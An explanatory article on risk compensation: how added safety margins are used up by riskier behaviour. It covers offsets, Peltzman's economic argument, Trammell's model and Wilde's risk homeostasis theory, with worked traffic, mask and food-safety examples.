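# Risk compensation and the consumption of added safety margins

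## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation is taking more risk in response to added protection. For example, a driver gets a car with better brakes and a stronger body, notices the difference, and drives a little faster. The driver trades part of the added safety for shorter journey times. James Hedlund, who surveyed the subject in his Haddon Memorial Lecture to a world conference on injury prevention in 2000, described the hypothesis as the idea that we "use up" the additional safety.

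Hardly anyone denies that some people sometimes take more risks when they are protected. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, want the concept abandoned, but even they call risk compensation commonplace in individuals and note that a cyclist may put on a helmet in order to ride fast. Researchers disagree about how large the effect is on average, whether it is ever large enough to make protection not worthwhile, and why it happens. The economist Sam Peltzman explained it as a rational response to protection that reduces the expected harm from risky conduct (the Peltzman effect), while the psychologist Gerald Wilde held that people adjust their conduct to keep perceived risk at a set level (risk homeostasis).

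Mantzari and colleagues note that some writers use "risk compensation" to mean a full return to a target level of risk, while others use it for any change in risky behaviour. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) uses it for cases where one health behaviour improves and another then gets worse. The broad sense covers any extra risk-taking in response to protection, whatever the mechanism or amount. It is the most useful because it doesn't settle the questions in dispute by definition.

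### Engineering effect and offset

Measuring risk compensation requires two quantities. The engineering effect is the reduction in harm that a safety measure would produce if nobody changed their behavior. The offset is the share of that reduction that changes in behavior cancel. At an offset of 0, people behave as before and get the full benefit. At 1, the benefit is gone. Above 1, there is more harm than there would have been without the measure.

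Suppose that 100 car occupants die each year, and that a new device cuts deaths per crash by 40%. If drivers don't change their behavior, 60 will die. But if they feel safer and have 20% more crashes, 60 × 1.2 = 72 will die. The device then saves 28 lives instead of 40. The difference of 12 is 30% of the expected 40, so the offset is 0.3.

That is still a good device. Crashes would have to rise by 67% to cancel its benefit (60 × 1.67 = 100). A device can save lives even if people drive worse with it, and their driving usually has to get much worse before it stops saving lives.

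The device does not protect pedestrians. If 30 of them died each year before, and their deaths rise in step with crashes, 36 die now. Drivers are still safer than before despite the extra risk they chose, but pedestrians are worse off. Counting everyone, deaths fall from 130 to 108, when they would have fallen to 90 had nobody changed their driving. The offset is now 18 of the 40 deaths the device would have prevented, or 0.45, and a 44% rise in crashes would cancel the whole gain. The offset therefore depends on whose deaths are counted, and a researcher who counts only occupants will overestimate the device's net benefit.

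The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), wrote the same relation another way:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × engineering change

Here f is a feedback parameter, the degree to which road users respond. In the example, 28 = (1 + f) × 40, so f = −0.3. In other words f is the offset with its sign reversed. Evans went through the traffic literature and sorted what he found by the value of f:

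| f | Offset | Result | One of Evans's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | below 0 | more safety than the engineers expected | a lower speed limit that also slows drivers on other roads (possible, he thought, but unproven) |
| 0 | 0 | exactly the expected gain | protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers don't know about |
| between −1 and 0 | between 0 and 1 | a smaller gain than expected | studded tyres |
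| −1 | 1 | no gain | driver education |
| below −1 | above 1 | more harm than before | painted pedestrian crossings |

The entry for painted crossings is the most surprising. In a five-year American study that Evans cites, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Even after allowing for the greater number of people using the painted crossings, a pedestrian was about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify. The entry at −1 is less certain because, as he concedes, nobody can show that a measure has no effect, only that its effect is smaller than some figure.

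Evans proposed replacing the term "risk compensation" with "human behavior feedback." He objected that the results range well beyond anything one could call compensation, and that the name assumes a mechanism before anyone has shown one. Both objections are fair, but the older name has stuck.

### Why the offset is hard to pin down

The weak point in either formula is the engineering effect, which is the effect the device would have if people didn't change their behavior. Nobody can observe this directly, so engineers estimate it from crash tests and from what happens to people in crashes with and without the device. Any error in the estimate carries over into the offset. If the device above really cuts deaths per crash by 30% but engineers estimated 40%, the same 28% fall in deaths gives a calculated offset of 0.3 when the true offset is 0.07. An over-optimistic crash test can therefore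 make risk compensation look substantial when there is almost none. Evans thought f could be found only by measuring it after a safety measure was in place, and then usually with great difficulty.

The same device can also have different offsets in different situations. Kacelnik and Kacelnik (2021), in *Behavioral risk compensation and the efficacy of nonpharmacological interventions*, illustrate this with a small model of face masks. They call the engineering effect the "raw effect" and the result after people have reacted the "net effect". In the model, a mask cuts the chance of infection at any given distance by 30%, and people who wear one stand half as far apart. The chance of infection falls with distance along an S-shaped curve, steep at around one metre and flatter on either side.

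If two people stand 1.5 metres apart without masks, the chance of infection is about 17%. Masks alone would lower it to 12%, but if the pair also move in to 75 centimetres, it rises to 41%, an offset of close to 6. For two people who start 75 centimetres apart, the chance is 58% without masks and would be 41% with masks alone. If they also halve their distance, it is 49%, an offset of 0.44. The same masks and the same halving of distance leave the first pair at much higher risk than they had without masks, and the second pair at moderately lower risk.

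The Kacelniks chose those figures for illustration and warn against using them as estimates. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of masks on distance in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. On Paris streets in 2021, masked or unmasked testers walked up to pedestrians, stopped a metre away and asked for directions. The team recorded how close the pedestrian then came in more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer to masked testers. The effect was larger in a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, where masks shortened the distance by 12 to 18%. The team concluded that this risk compensation was small compared with the protection masks gave. They put their results into the Kacelniks' model with assumptions unfavourable to masks, namely that a mask stops only half of infections and that people come 15 centimetres closer,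 and the offset stayed below 1.

Mantzari and colleagues argue that, for a population, the test is the average change in the outcome, such as cycling injuries and deaths after a helmet law. They would therefore consider conduct the wrong thing to measure. Their test seems right for a government deciding whether to pass the law. But an average can hide who is harmed, and the pedestrians in the worked example are a reason to look at more than one average.

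### What else can look like risk compensation

Riskier behaviour after a protection is introduced is not enough to show risk compensation. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) complain that researchers on PrEP, a medicine that people take to prevent HIV infection, often treat any change in sexual behaviour as risk compensation. They note that isolating the effect would require a trial comparing people who believe the medicine lowers their risk with people who believe it doesn't, and that no one could ethically run such a trial. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and several other things can also lead to riskier behaviour after a protection is introduced.

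Moral hazard is carelessness that comes from someone else paying for the loss. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* gives the example of a shop owner with good theft insurance, who may take less trouble over locking up at night. A seat belt makes injury less likely, whereas insurance only changes who pays for the loss. Drivers have both kinds of protection. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied the US states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability after a crash. They found that wider insurance raised traffic deaths. No-fault laws also raised them, by about 6% according to the paper's abstract and about 10% according to *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary from NBER, the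 research bureau that issued the paper.

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes that insurance can make people less careful before a loss and readier to file a claim after one. Only the carelessness beforehand matters for safety. Moral hazard and risk compensation sometimes overlap. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt and hits a pedestrian has also made someone else bear the consequences.

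Disinhibition is the loss of self-restraint. Rojas Castro and colleagues give the example of a drunk person who becomes aggressive or has risky sex because they have stopped caring about the risk. Suppose a sober man is compensating for his new brakes by speeding, and another man is speeding because he is drunk. If both had bad brakes, the sober man would slow down, but the drunk man would not, because his speed never depended on his brakes.

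Selection distorts the statistics most. *Advantageous Selection* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that a passenger should worry about a driver who wears no seat belt. The unbelted driver has more to lose and so has an incentive to drive more carefully, but people who skip the belt are probably fonder of risk, or less concerned about safety, in many other ways too. Hemenway's *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (1992) reported a similar pattern in survey data, where people who bought motor liability insurance were less likely than others to drink and drive. In *Examining the Effects of Motorcyclist Risk Behavior and Protective Behavior* (2026), riders who wore protective gear had somewhat fewer crashes. The gear itself is unlikely to explain this, since a helmet mostly works after the crash has started. The study's explanation is that careful riders wear gear.

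Selection of this sort hides risk compensation, because the protected people were safer to begin with. Selection can also make risk compensation appear where there is none. Evans reports that, relative to the number of cars on the road, crashes between two small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths than crashes between two large ones, although a driver in a small-car crash was 2.35 times as likely to suffer serious injury or death. Perhaps people drive small cars more carefully, or perhaps people who like speed buy big, powerful cars, which another researcher suggested as a partial explanation. Comparing owners with non-owners can't distinguish between these explanations. That requires a study in which chance or a law decides who gets the protection, or one that observes the same person with and without it.

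Greater exposure means more trips, none of them riskier than before. NBER's summary mentions that drivers with lighter liability might drive more often and further. If crashes rise by 20% with the device that cuts deaths per crash by 40%, but only because people drive 20% more miles, occupant deaths still come to 72. Deaths per mile, however, have fallen by the full 40%, so the offset is zero. People are driving no worse than before, and they presumably benefit from the extra trips. The effect on pedestrians is the same either way. An offset figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on deaths per mile or deaths per year.

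### Safety margins and buffers

A seat belt protects people during a crash, but a lot of protection works earlier, by keeping them away from the point where things go wrong. The safety margin is the distance between where an agent operates and where harm begins, and it can be measured in metres, seconds or tonnes. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver or an AI system.

People noticed long ago that drivers use up added safety margins. Evans quotes Gibson and Crooks, who wrote in 1938 that better brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". They reasoned that a driver learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same ratio between it and the clear road ahead. For example, a driver who needs 30 metres to stop and likes 60 metres of clear road has 30 metres to spare. If Gibson and Crooks were right, better brakes that cut the stopping distance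 to 20 metres would lead the driver to settle for 40 metres of clear road, reducing the margin to 20 metres.

In experiments, drivers have used up only part of an added safety margin. Evans and Herman sat people in a stationary car on a private road and asked for the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could set the stationary car to accelerate strongly or weakly. Strong acceleration added 0.50 seconds of margin, and drivers used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. Each driver was tested with both settings, so selection can't explain the result. A share of the seconds is not the same as a share of the crashes, however, as the mask curve shows. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also took a bend faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. Vrolix cites two terms from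 the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik: the "structural" safety margin is what the road and the vehicle provide, and the "behavioural" safety margin is what results once drivers have adapted to it.

A buffer is a safety margin created by a rule that forbids conduct somewhat short of the point where harm begins. Suppose a bridge will fail under a 40-tonne lorry, and a sign forbids lorries over 20 tonnes. The 20-tonne margin allows for inaccurate scales and rusty bolts. Its engineering effect is the reduction in collapses it would produce if everyone behaved as they would have without it. But a haulier who learns that the bridge fails only at 40 tonnes may decide that 25 is fine, and an inspector who also knows about the margin may weigh fewer lorries.

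## The economic argument that added safety invites more risk

The haulier who takes 25 tonnes over the bridge earns money on the extra load and adds little danger. Economists think about a driver with a new seat belt in much the same way. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the idea to Lave and Weber, who proposed it in 1970, and to Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 applied it rigorously to the American car safety rules of the 1960s.

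### Peltzman's premises

The reasoning behind Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) comes down to this:

1. Drivers want to avoid crashes, but they also want things that make a crash more likely, such as getting home sooner.
2. Protection lowers the harm a driver can expect from taking a little more risk.
3. People buy more of a thing when its price falls.
4. So protected drivers take more risk.

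Peltzman used the term "driving intensity" for what a driver gains by giving up some safety. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, quotes him: "More speed, thrills, etc., can be obtained only by forgoing some safety." The chapter's own examples include rolling past stop signs and hunting for a song while driving. The driver doesn't have to want the risk itself, only to accept it in exchange for these benefits.

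Suppose overtaking a lorry on a bend saves a minute, one attempt in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a crash would be as bad for the driver as losing $1 million. The expected cost of overtaking is then $10, so a driver who would pay $7 to save the minute stays behind the lorry. A seat belt that halves the harm from a crash lowers the expected cost to $5, and the same driver now pulls out. The driver's belt doesn't protect the people in the oncoming car, who now face a danger they didn't face before.

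Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that the premises lacked empirical support. In Robertson's summary, Peltzman's drivers take risks to have more time for earning money. That is an unlikely motive for a teenager driving on a Saturday night, but the argument only requires that drivers get something they value from risk, which could be excitement instead of income.

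The other premises are easiest to believe when someone takes protection away. The economist Armen Alchian suggested mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart, and predicted that drivers would tailgate much less. The economist David Henderson gives a milder example in *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (Econlib, 2023). His daughter, aged about seven, wanted to undo her seat belt on the motorway to get a book from the back of the car. Her parents agreed, and Henderson slowed from 65 or 70 mph to 55 until she had the book.

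Peltzman had another reason to expect safety rules to save fewer lives than engineers predicted. Some buyers would have bought the devices without the law. This reduces the law's effect, but it isn't risk compensation, because nobody drives differently. It matters to his argument because a rule can encourage riskier driving only if it gives people more protection than they would have bought. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the same year, he thought it plausible that the American rules had done so.

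### Direction without size

In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), Peltzman said that his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response but argue about its magnitude. Robertson is an exception, but the theory is least helpful on magnitude. As Henderson points out, the argument applies the law of demand, which predicts that people will buy more when the price falls, but not how much more. Offsets of 0.2, 1 and 1.5 would all be consistent with that law.

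LibreTexts offers a model in which the offset is exactly 1. Driving intensity equals safety features multiplied by accident risk, and the driver's satisfaction equals intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. With safety features at 1, the driver's best choice is an accident risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks so that they show up on a graph.) If the safety features double, the driver's best choice is to double the intensity, which leaves the risk at 50%. An engineer who assumed that the intensity would stay the same would have predicted a risk of 25%.

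Economists explain this as two effects that cancel. Driving more intensely now adds less risk than before, so the driver does more of it and accepts more risk to do so, which is the substitution effect. The driver is also better off overall, as if after a pay rise, and uses part of the gain to be safer, which is the income effect. With other preferences, either effect could be larger.

The exact cancellation follows from the choice of formula. In the general version, the driver gives safety a weight c and intensity a weight d, and the best level of risk is d/(c + d), which doesn't depend on the car's safety features. A driver who gives safety three times the weight of intensity therefore runs a 25% risk however safe the car becomes. Cautious and reckless drivers alike offset the whole improvement.

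*Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) examines what determines how much of a regulation's benefit people offset by taking less care. In the model, a regulation reduces the loss from an accident, while potential victims spend money on care to make an accident less likely. They choose the level of care that minimises the expected loss plus the cost of care. The size of the offset then depends on how quickly the returns to care diminish. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* (Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues, 2007) applies the model to food poisoning.

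For example, suppose a regulation cuts the loss from an accident from $100 to $25. Before the regulation, people choose enough care to bring the probability down to 10%, so the expected loss is $10. If they kept up the same care, it would fall to $2.50. What happens instead depends on the relation between the probability and y, the dollars spent on care:

| Probability of an accident | Share of the remaining danger that one more dollar of care removes | Expected loss after people adjust | Offset |
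|---|---|---|---|
| 1/y | shrinking | $5 | 0.33 |
| exp(−y/10) | constant | $10 | 1 |
| (1 − y/63)² | growing | $25 | 3 |

In the bottom row, $63 of care would eliminate the danger, and people spend about $43 when an accident costs $100. When an accident costs only $25, it is no longer worth avoiding, so they stop taking care and have one every time. In general, the offset exceeds 1 when the logarithm of the probability curves downwards as care increases, and stays below 1 when it curves upwards. Hause also found that more risk-averse people offset a larger share of the benefit, presumably because they were already taking more care and so had more to drop.

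### Trammell's model

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model in which safety improvements can backfire even when everyone is rational and well informed. His running example is a company deciding how capable an AI system to release, but the model also applies to anyone who gains from pursuing an activity more intensely and might lose everything in a disaster.

An agent chooses an intensity C, which can be zero or any positive number. Other people have already supplied an amount of safety effort, S. The agent survives with probability exp(−C/S), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. At C = 0 survival is certain. Survival falls as C rises, and falls more slowly when S is large. An agent who survives gets a payoff of C + k, and one who doesn't gets 0. The constant k is therefore the value of abstaining, meaning how much better it is to do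 nothing and stay safe than to suffer the disaster. The agent maximises

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more intensity raises the payoff from surviving, at a rate of exp(−C/S). It also lowers the chance of surviving to enjoy that payoff, which costs exp(−C/S) × (C + k)/S. The agent should keep raising C until the gain and the cost are equal. That happens when (C + k)/S = 1, so the best intensity is

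C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the agent does best to abstain. Otherwise, putting S − k in place of C gives

probability of survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so the probability of survival goes down. The table gives the results for k = 1, k = 0, and k = 1 with intensity capped at 3.

| Safety effort S | Best C, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Survival, k = 0 | Survival, k = 1, C at most 3 |
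|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

With k = 1 and little safety effort, the activity is so dangerous that the agent avoids it and is certain to survive. Doubling S from 1 to 2 makes the activity worth trying, and the probability of survival drops to 0.61. Doubling S again, to 4, lowers it to 0.47. If the agent had stayed at C = 1, the second doubling would have raised survival to 0.78. The offset for that step is about 1.8.

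With k = 0, abstaining is as bad as the disaster, and the agent raises C in exact proportion to S, so survival stays at 0.37 and the offset is 1. A partial offset requires a negative k, meaning that the agent would rather suffer the disaster than abstain. Few people feel that way about driving. With k = −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.22 to 0.29, but survival would have reached 0.47 if intensity had not changed. In this version of the model, then, safety effort backfires in the ordinary case, where the agent would rather abstain than suffer the disaster.

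The agent is better off even with the extra risk. With k = 1, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. It has to rise, because an agent who disliked the extra risk could keep the old intensity and be safer. Henderson made a similar point to Peltzman when Peltzman first presented his results at a UCLA workshop, arguing that driving more intensely is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. The extra risk harms people who share the danger but get none of the payoff. Insurance also passes some of the cost to others, and *On the Consequences of Behavioural Adaptations in the Cost-Benefits Analysis* (Gossner and Picard, 2005) includes this effect in its rules for judging road improvements.

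### Survival and intensity as substitutes

Trammell explains why k makes so much difference by comparing intensity and survival to carrots and potatoes. If farmers find a cheaper way to grow carrots, shoppers will buy more carrots, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes. A shopper who only wants calories treats the vegetables as substitutes and switches to carrots, while one who likes a fixed ratio of carrot to potato in a stew treats them as complements and spends some of the savings on potatoes.

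In this model, doubling safety effort S lets the agent double intensity at any given chance of survival, so the agent gives up less survival for the same gain in intensity. When k = 0, the expected payoff is survival multiplied by intensity. Neither has value without the other, and the agent keeps the same chance of survival as S rises. When k is positive, survival has value even without intensity. The agent then settles for low intensity when S is low, and accepts a lower chance of survival in return for more intensity as S rises.

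At the best choice of intensity, C, one more unit raises the payoff by the same percentage as it lowers survival, so C + k must equal safety effort, S. If k = 1 and S doubles from 2 to 4, C rises from 1 to 3. Danger depends on the ratio of intensity to safety effort, so it rises too, because intensity triples while safety effort only doubles.

Some protection instead increases how much safety people gain by taking less risk. For example, a crash barrier that holds a car at 60 mph but not at 90 does nothing for a driver who stays at 90, but it gives that driver a new reason to slow down. Peltzman's second premise fails here, because the barrier increases the extra danger of going from 60 to 90. Trammell recommends looking for measures of this kind, which help most at the moderate intensity that people were going to choose anyway.

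The backfire doesn't require the exponential curve, but the curve exaggerates it. With that curve, even a small increase from C = 0 carries a noticeable risk, whereas most activities have a gentle version that is practically safe. If survival is 1 − C²/S instead, it stays close to 1 while C is small. With k = 0, survival is then two thirds whatever S is, so the offset is still 1. With k = 1, more than tripling S, from 5 to 16, lowers survival only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75.

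### Where the premises fail

The model's strongest assumption is that the agent can always gain by going further. The last column of the first table for Trammell's model instead caps intensity at 3. The agent reaches that cap at S = 4, where survival is lowest. Beyond that point intensity can't rise, so all the extra safety goes into survival, which returns to its S = 2 level of 0.61 at S = 6 and reaches 0.69 at S = 8. Survival never quite returns to 1, because the agent is no longer abstaining.

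Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical where gains are limited and abstaining is better than disaster. An airline pilot who flew as if crashing were impossible would save the passengers a few minutes at most, so riskier flying offsets little of any further safety work in aviation. A racing driver, by contrast, can often turn a little more speed into a win. A sharp ceiling on gains is a simplification. Gains usually tail off gradually, so added safety can still lead people to take slightly more risk even when they are already close to doing everything they want.

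The result therefore depends on how much fear of harm is holding people back. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away from it. If heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol and kill more people than alcohol does now. Most of those deaths would be among new users, and C in his model covers how widely people do something as well as how recklessly they do it. Some of what the model counts as offset is therefore just more people taking part, which the stricter accounting would separate from changes in conduct.

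A rule can also cap C. If a ban keeps the agent with k = 1 from raising C above 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78, the full engineering effect. This gain depends on the ban holding, because the agent would still prefer C = 3.

The model also assumes that the agent knows how much protection there is. An agent who always believes S to be twice its true value chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, that lowers survival from 0.61 to 0.22. Yet this steady overconfidence doesn't change whether added safety helps or backfires, since k still settles that. Mistakes about the size of an improvement can change it. Take k = 0 and an increase in S from 1 to 4:

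| What the agent believes | New C | Survival, up or down from 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| S has not changed | 1 | 0.78 |
| S has doubled | 2 | 0.61 |
| S has quadrupled (correct) | 4 | 0.37 |
| S has risen sixteenfold | 16 | 0.02 |

Protection works best when people underestimate it, as with the beams inside car doors that most drivers don't know about. Exaggerating protection can be worse than providing none. Trammell infers that telling people they are less safe than they think may do more good than making them safer, at least if they believe it.

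Evidence on how people respond to news of protection is weaker than the algebra. Nganje and colleagues asked 2,552 burger eaters three times, two weeks apart, how they liked their burgers, scoring well done as 1, medium as 2 and rare as 3. The average was 1.962 at first. It fell to 1.377 in the second survey, which included a warning about deadly *E. coli*, and returned to 1.964 in the third, which described successful new safety controls in meat plants. The final score is practically the same as the first, so people wanted their burgers no rarer than before they had read anything. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that good news may cause more than full offset. The good news may have cancelled the warning, or the warning may have worn off in two weeks. They are on firmer ground in pointing out that meat can pick up bacteria after it leaves the plant, so a shopper who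 takes cleaner plants to mean a safe burger is overestimating the protection.

The agent in the model adjusts at once, while real people need time to notice that they are safer and change their habits. Until they do, they get the full engineering effect. If the agent with k = 1 also adjusted slowly, doubling S from 2 to 4 would first raise its survival from 0.61 to 0.78, and survival would fall to 0.47 only later. A researcher who measured before people adjusted would find an offset of 0 and conclude that the measure had worked. If the adjustment takes years, the early gain may still be worth having, but the researcher would have to keep measuring to find out whether it lasted.

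## Risk homeostasis and the idea of a target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the population's target level of risk. This target is the amount of risk people will accept in return for the benefits of driving. Wilde therefore thought that the early gain from a safety measure fades unless the measure also makes people want to take less risk. The theory's name comes from biology, where homeostasis describes the way a body keeps its temperature steady.

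### The feedback loop

Wilde describes the process in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), part of a reference work on workplace safety from the International Labour Organization:

1. Drivers perceive some level of risk.
2. They compare it with their target.
3. If the two differ, they adjust, for example by changing speed or paying more attention.
4. Everyone's driving over a year produces that year's accidents.
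5. Those accidents affect how much risk the survivors perceive, and the loop starts again.

Wilde compares risk homeostasis to a thermostat. Opening a window in winter cools the room for a while, but the heating brings the temperature back to the setting. A slow boiler or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing more widely, but only turning the dial changes the average.

Suppose drivers have a target of 10 accidents per million hours, and better brakes would reduce the rate to 6 at the old speeds. The rate may well drop at first, but once drivers notice that they are safer, they speed up until it is back at 10. The whole gain is then lost, so the offset is 1. If the brakes got worse instead, drivers would slow down until the rate fell back to 10. Wilde allows one exception, which is when people consistently misjudge the risk. Actual risk will then stay away from the target,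 just as a thermostat that reads two degrees high leaves the house two degrees too cold.

In Wilde's theory, the target depends on the expected benefits and costs of both risky and safe conduct. Paying couriers per parcel raises the benefit of speeding and therefore their target, while a bonus for a year without accidents lowers it. Wilde favoured such bonuses, and cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace accident prevention in which incentives and recognition generally did more for safety than engineering improvements. That is a good argument for incentives, but engineering improvements could be less effective and still prevent many accidents.

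### Accidents per hour, per head and per kilometre

Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives Wilde's claim as a formula:

A = R × H × N

A is the total accident loss, including deaths, injuries and economic costs. R is the population's average target risk, H is the average number of hours each person spends on the road, and N is the number of people. The claim is therefore about loss per hour, averaged over everyone in a country or region. It doesn't require each driver to run the same risk at every moment.

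For example, suppose a town has 100,000 drivers who each drive 300 hours a year and have 10 accidents per million hours, which makes 300 accidents a year in total. If better roads let them average 60 km/h instead of 40, and they keep the same hours and target level of risk, they still have 300 accidents a year. But they now drive 1.8 billion kilometres instead of 1.2 billion, so accidents per kilometre fall by a third, which is compatible with Wilde's theory.

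By the formula, accidents per head equal R × H, so if R stays constant and people drive 50% more hours, accidents per head should rise by 50%. Yet Wilde applies the theory to accidents per head as well as accidents per hour. As evidence, he says that accidents per head showed no downward trend over the twentieth century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, although accidents per kilometre fell a great deal. Without a record of the hours people drove, we can infer little from this about accidents per hour.

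### A set point compared with a trade-off

Peltzman's trade-off is compatible with any offset, but Wilde's theory predicts an offset of 1 for every measure that people notice and that does not change their target level of risk.

The difficulty is that Wilde's target also comes from costs and benefits. He describes it as the level of risk at which the driver's overall utility is highest, which sounds very much like the economists' driver. A seat belt lowers the expected cost of risky driving, which is one of the four things that determine the target, so by Wilde's own account it might raise the target. For the offset to be exactly 1, the best level of risk has to stay the same however good the protection is. That holds for the formula in the LibreTexts chapter, but not for most others. Either risk homeostasis is a special case of the economic theory, or people really do have something like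 a thermostat. (An AI agent that gains from risk and has to stay under a risk cap could have a set point by design.)

Some observations would help to tell the two theories apart:

| Observation | A set point predicts | A trade-off predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets for many different noticeable measures | all close to 1, given time | different offsets for different measures |
| Perceived risk once people have adjusted | the same as before | lower, the same or higher |
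| Protection for people who gain little by going further | they take more risk somewhere else | most of the safety gain lasts |
| A new and permanent danger | the accident rate returns to its old level | it may settle above or below its old level |

Rewards for safety are no help here, because both theories predict that they reduce harm.

### Sweden changes sides

In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then later returned to their previous trend. The same happened when Iceland switched. Wilde's explanation is that drivers overestimated the danger and were too careful until they learned that the roads were safer than they had thought. He cited such switches again in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate with Robertson and Pless.

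The initial fall in accidents is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but the return to trend is much weaker evidence for a set point. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor note in *Risk homeostasis theory* that neither side of the road is intrinsically more dangerous. Once Swedes had got used to driving on the right, they faced much the same roads and risks as before, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old accident rate. A permanent new danger would have been a better test of whether drivers have a set point.

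### Evans's objections and Wilde's reply

*Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (Evans, 1986) compared the theory with a wide variety of accident records and found all of them incompatible with it. Evans accepted that road users can completely cancel the effect of a safety measure, but found that they don't often do it.

People most readily object to risk homeostasis by pointing to the long fall in deaths per kilometre. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans reports that the American rate was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde can explain part of this fall by measuring deaths per hour instead of per kilometre, as in the example of the town. But that would explain all of it only if average speeds had risen more than tenfold, say from 30 km/h to over 300 km/h.

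Evans also points out that risk varies enormously within a single trip. Junctions are far more dangerous than the road between them, and drivers cannot equalise the two, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising. This is less of a problem for Wilde, because his claim is about average risk over time. The comparison between 1921 and 1988 is harder for him to answer, though he could say that the target fell, or that deaths are only one part of accident loss.

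In *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, Wilde (1986) answered the seven cases in Evans's paper one by one. He called one mistaken and another incomplete or guesswork, and complained that others ignored changes in the economy or in people's exposure to traffic. He argued that all seven had alternative explanations that fitted his theory. He conceded that refuting a refutation doesn't make a theory valid, and asked for well-controlled field experiments in place of old accident records, which people could argue about for ever.

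Wilde later cited an experiment of roughly this kind. Finnish researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre. That looks like an offset of at least 1. But the economic theory also allows full offset in particular cases, whereas Wilde's theory requires it whenever drivers notice the protection and their target level of risk stays the same.

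### Inferring the target afterwards

Nobody has a way to measure people's target level of risk. Wilde, in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, shows that traffic deaths per head in seven nations varied with the state of the economy, and attributes this to changes in the risk people accept. A boom may raise the target by making hurrying more worthwhile, but it may also lead to more leisure trips, and Evans mentions speculation that these are more dangerous than driving to work. Deaths per head would then rise without any change in the target.

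If researchers infer the target from the accident rate, no accident rate can contradict the theory, because they can attribute any fall in deaths to a lower target and the absence of a fall to an unchanged one. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, considers the theory plausible but untestable, since nobody can measure the target and no index covers every kind of accident loss. Evans complains that the theory changed as criticisms accumulated, until it became a "moving nebulous target".

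A fairer test would specify in advance what should change the target level of risk and what shouldn't. Jackson ran such a test with 24 people in a driving simulator. Each drove four ten-minute sessions, with a high or low speed limit and a penalty of 50 cents or $2 for causing an accident. Wilde's theory predicts that the penalty will affect accidents, because it changes the cost of risk, and that the speed limit will not, because drivers will take their risks in other ways. The results agreed with both predictions. But the economic theory also predicts the effect of the penalty, and with only 24 drivers Jackson could easily have missed a modest effect of the speed limit.

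### Whether people can perceive the risk

In *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*, the psychologist Frank McKenna lists four assumptions that the theory depends on. People must have a simple idea of accident risk, detect every change in it, and be able to compensate completely over time. It must also be impossible to discourage or prevent them from compensating.

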